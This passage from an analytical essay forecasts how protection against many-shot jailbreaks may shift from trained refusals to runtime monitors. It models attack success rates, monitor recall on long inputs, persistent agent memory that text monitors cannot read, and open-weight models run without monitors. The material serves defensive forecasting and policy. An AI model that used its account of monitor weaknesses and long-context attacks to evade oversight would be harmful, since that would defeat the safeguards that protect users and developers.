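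A second monitor could make up the difference if it caught about 72% of the attacks Iris missed at p = 30%, or about 86% at p = 60%. But attacks that one monitor misses are often hard for another to catch, and if either monitor can block a session, most of their false alarms add up.

### Attempts and goals

The 8.27% refers to single attempts by the automated attacker Shade, which made about 176 attempts at each of 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. The burden share is very different when counted by behaviour. Beam alone withstood every attempt at 11 of the 88. For another 61, Iris caught every attempt that got past Beam. At least one attempt got past both defences for the remaining 16. The monitor was therefore needed for 61 of the 72 behaviours that were fully blocked, or 85%.

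Another test of Beam shows how much persistence matters. Reflection AI's own automated attacker achieved half of 100 harmful goals within 30 queries each, and 84% within 256.

Monitors may therefore already provide most of the protection against someone who can keep trying. Both counts come from a replay of recorded attacks, in which Shade could not adapt to Iris and nobody suspended an account after repeated flags. Counting by attempt is more practical for a forecast because most published rates are per attempt, but it understates how much a developer depends on monitoring to stop determined attackers.

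### When the model and the monitor fail together

Long inputs can raise p and lower r at the same time. If they halved Iris's recall from 93.2% to 46.6%, the residual at p = 30% would be 0.30 × 0.534, or about 16%, nearly thirty times the 0.56% in the original test. At the same p, the burden share would fall from 28.5% to about 17% because the monitor would stop less.

Without repairs, a guard model could realistically lose half its recall on long inputs. In *LongGuard*, recall fell by between two fifths and two thirds on the longest inputs, depending on the filler. Probes may do better, but there is little evidence from long agent sessions. Excluding the deployment data, the Iris test had only 91 harmful sessions in which the first harmful chunk came after 8,000 tokens.

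Averages can hide this problem. Suppose 10% of attempts use long inputs, with p at 60% and recall at 46.6%, while the rest match Beam's original figures. Average p is then 13.4% and average recall is 88.5%, which suggests a residual of 1.5%. The true residual is 3.7%, because the monitor is weakest on the inputs that most often defeat the model. In general,

residual = (average p) × (1 − average r) − cov(p, r)

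The covariance, cov(p, r), is negative when recall is lowest on the inputs with the highest p, so subtracting it raises the residual. A developer can avoid the mistake by testing the model and its monitors together and reporting results separately for each input length.

### How long an improvement in training lasts

Training also has to keep pace with the amount of context an attacker can use. Suppose it multiplies n*, the number of demonstrations needed to overcome a model's refusals, by F. If usable context grows g-fold a year, the gain lasts

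t = log F / log g years

Context growth would offset a fourfold rise in n* in about 5 months if usable context grew 30-fold a year, and in 2 years if it doubled yearly. The table starts from a window of one million tokens at the end of 2026. Its last two columns show how much training would have to raise the intercept C over two years to keep the same protection, if the floor K is zero.

| Yearly growth | Window at the end of 2028 | How long a fourfold rise in n* lasts | Rise in C needed if α = 0.5 | Rise in C needed if α = 0.1 |
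|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | Indefinitely | None | None |
| 2-fold | 4 million | 2 years | 2-fold | 1.15-fold |
| 10-fold | 100 million | 7 months | 10-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 30-fold | 900 million | 5 months | 30-fold | 2-fold |

The exponent α matters as much as the growth rate. If α is 0.1, doubling C would be enough for two years even if context grew 30-fold a year.

Flagship models' context windows have barely grown since early 2025, so the upper rows are probably the better guide. But growth may come in jumps. If a developer moved from a million tokens to the 4 million that SubQ Savant accepts, that one release would immediately cancel a fourfold rise in n*.

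### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

The ranges for p and r below are judgements about attempts against a hosted model whose developer runs monitors. The other two columns follow from the formulas.

| Scenario | p | r | Burden share | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context stalls and training improves | 2% to 10% | 90% to 95% | 2% to 10% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Context grows and the exponent persists | 13% to 34% | 85% to 97% | 12% to 33% | 0.4% to 5% |
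| Persistent memory becomes common | 10% to 40% | 70% to 95% | 7% to 39% | 0.5% to 12% |

#### Context stalls and training improves

Flagship models' context windows have stayed near a million tokens, and at least two results suggest that training can counter many-shot demonstrations at moderate lengths. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a small Llama model so that adding more demonstrations did little to make the attack more effective, and GPT-OSS-20B resisted up to 128 demonstrations in Dai and Patel's tests.

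The share of attempts that get through would still not fall to zero. Even without demonstrations, GPT-OSS-20B failed to refuse 10.3% of the harmful requests in those tests, although some of its answers may have been useless. The upper limit of 10% for p is close to that figure and to Beam's 8.27%. The lower limit of 2% assumes that developers also make progress against jailbreaks that don't rely on long contexts.

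The clearest sign of this scenario would be published tests in which compliance stays the same as context grows to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Other signs would be safety training on examples as long as the context window, and agent products that keep their default context well below the maximum.

#### Context grows and the exponent persists

Epoch AI gives several reasons why developers will want longer contexts. Reinforcement learning on harder tasks needs room for long attempts, and checking a long answer can take a long chain of reasoning. But longer runs slow research, since a team may wait weeks to learn whether a new method works. Cheaper designs such as SubQ Savant's reduce the cost but don't remove this delay.

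The evidence that the exponent persists is older. In Anthropic's tests, training left the exponent largely unchanged, and Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of that work, wrote that many-shot jailbreaking might be hard to eliminate. Arora and colleagues found a related problem in small models trained on synthetic data: the larger of these models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. Ackerman and Panickssery's result is evidence against this scenario, but it covers only up to 48 demonstrations.

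The range for p comes from varying the share of harmful attempts that use long inputs from 10% to 50%, assuming that the model lets through 60% of those attempts and 8.27% of the rest. For p to reach 30%, about 42% of harmful attempts would have to use long inputs.

That would be a large change. The basic many-shot attack needs API access because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented earlier turns, as Anthropic noted in 2024. Agents could raise the proportion without such an attack, since their histories grow long in ordinary use. But those histories contain few harmful demonstrations, so 60% is probably too high for them.

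Signs to watch for include flagship models with context windows of 4 million tokens or more without a surcharge, and compliance that keeps rising in tests with thousands of demonstrations. Copied formatting might give an earlier warning in some models. When Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same neutral word, Llama 3.1 8B copied it in 86.9% of its refusals, so the demonstrations were influencing the model even when it refused. Gemma almost never copied a set opening phrase when it refused.

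#### Persistent memory becomes common

Epoch AI sees very long contexts as a possible route to continual learning, in which a model keeps gaining knowledge after deployment. An agent could keep months of work in its context and use idle time to connect new information with old. If a day's work takes 100,000 tokens, a 4-million-token window would hold 40 days of work and a 100-million-token window nearly three years. An agent with a smaller window could do something similar by keeping notes, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly already does.

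Persistent memory would remove the safeguard users now get, without thinking about safety, by starting a new chat. Epoch AI observes that people do this because earlier mistakes in a long conversation can influence a model too much. A new chat also removes harmful demonstrations, planted instructions and drift from the model's trained character, all of which an agent with permanent memory may carry into the next task.

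Monitoring would become harder too. A monitor that reads one session at a time can miss a plan that develops over several weeks. Epoch AI also suggests storing experience as a learned version of the model's cached intermediate results, which could hold more detail than a written summary. Text monitors could not read such a memory. Probes could still read the activations it produces, but they would probably need new training data.

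The ranges are wide because no experiment has measured p or r with months of accumulated memory. The highest residual, 12%, occurs when the model often gives way and the monitor misses 30% of the resulting attacks. Developers who took this risk seriously would check what agents write to memory, let users restore an earlier version, and publish safety tests on models with old memories. A more worrying sign would be incidents in which an instruction from one session caused harm in a later one.

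#### A central estimate

Notes and other simple memory are already in use, while context windows far beyond a million tokens remain rare. Reasonable weights might be 50% for stalled context with better training, 35% for persistent memory and 15% for growing context with an unchanged exponent. If we take the middle of each range, the expected burden share at the end of 2028 is about 14%, nearly twice the 7.8% in the Iris test. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from stalled context to persistent memory would raise the expected share to about 18%.

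The weights are rough, and persistent memory could develop alongside either of the other scenarios. But even at the top of the widest range, where the burden share is 39%, trained behaviour would stop most harmful attempts.

The closest published predictions give the direction of this shift but not its size. Epoch AI argues that longer contexts could have large effects even if they grow at a fraction of their past rate, but it doesn't discuss what this means for refusals or monitors. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that capability is moving from training to deployment and that governance has to follow it, but doesn't estimate how much safety work will move to monitoring.

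### Models that anyone can download

A developer who releases a model's weights cannot make users run a monitor. If a user runs the model without one, r and the burden share are both zero, and the residual equals p. The user can also fine-tune the refusals away, which brings p close to 100% without any long context. Filtering the training data lasts longer than refusals do, but a search tool can supply much of what the filter removed.

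In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If the gap lasts, a dangerous hacking capability that developers control with monitors on a hosted model will probably be available in a downloadable model, without monitors, about half a year later.

The burden share barely reflects this problem. Suppose 20% of harmful attempts move to downloaded models that let through 95% of them, while the other 80% face Beam and Iris. The overall residual rises from 0.56% to about 19%, but the burden share only falls from 7.8% to 7.7%.

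Many people use downloadable models through a hosting company, which can run monitors. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for using Iris with SGLang and vLLM, two programs for running models on servers. Long contexts make hosting more likely because they need a lot of memory. But the host decides whether to use a monitor, and a customer who dislikes the decision can switch to another host.

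Ansari distinguishes these services from models on private machines, which have no shared system that anyone could monitor, so the remaining option is to control the hardware. Decentralized networks, which split a request among many computers, fall in between. The network may have an identity that an authority can deal with, but its computers can be in different countries, each holding only a fragment of the request.

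### What regulators could require

According to Ansari, the compute thresholds in current AI rules apply to training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but doesn't count the computation used to run them afterwards. Ansari's taxonomy lists 20 mechanisms that regulators could apply while a model is running. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the evidence is trustworthy, and seven restrict what the system can do.

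Ansari rates 15 of the 20 mechanisms as deployable, based mainly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. "Deployable" here means that at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology, which may not work well enough for regulation. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari, so the ratings are reasonable but not precise.

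These five bear most directly on long contexts and retrieval:

| Mechanism | What already exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of outputs and sometimes inputs | All four companies offer or run filters | The four designs give different guarantees |
| Records of retrieved documents | All four offer retrieval with citations | The model generates the citations, and the records are not tamper-proof |
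| Limits on tokens per minute | Anthropic's limits run from 30,000 input tokens to as many as 10 million | A large customer has ample room for long attacks |
| Customer identity and request logs | OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google for 90 at its standard level | An instruction in an agent's memory could outlast the logs |
| Access to a model's reasoning | Three companies expose it in some form | The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer |

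Ansari rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources and three against the most capable users. None is adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, because nearly all depend on the system's operator cooperating.

Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. It can remove safeguards that depend on the model's behaviour, but separate classifiers, account limits and suspensions can still work if the provider controls the platform. Moving more of the protection outside the weights therefore makes it harder to remove by fine-tuning on a hosted service, but easier to leave out when someone downloads the model.

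The taxonomy may understate what regulators could ask of the companies that run the largest models. Ansari treats monitoring a model's internal activations as research, because none of the four companies offers it to customers. But Google DeepMind already uses probes to check Gemini traffic for cyber misuse.

Requiring companies to have a filter would also reveal little about how well it works, since a guard model that misses most harmful passages in long inputs would satisfy the rule. Regulators could instead require companies to report recall and false positive rates at several input lengths, up to the longest they sell, along with the residual when the model and its monitors work together. Companies already publish evaluation results, but Ansari points out that outsiders have to trust the developer's own account, so independent testers would need access to both the model and its monitors.

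Monitoring individual requests also raises legal questions that rules about training do not. Ansari compares it to surveillance of communications and considers it unresolved whether existing privacy laws allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need. Persistent memory would make the question more pressing, because checking one request could require reading months of a person's work.
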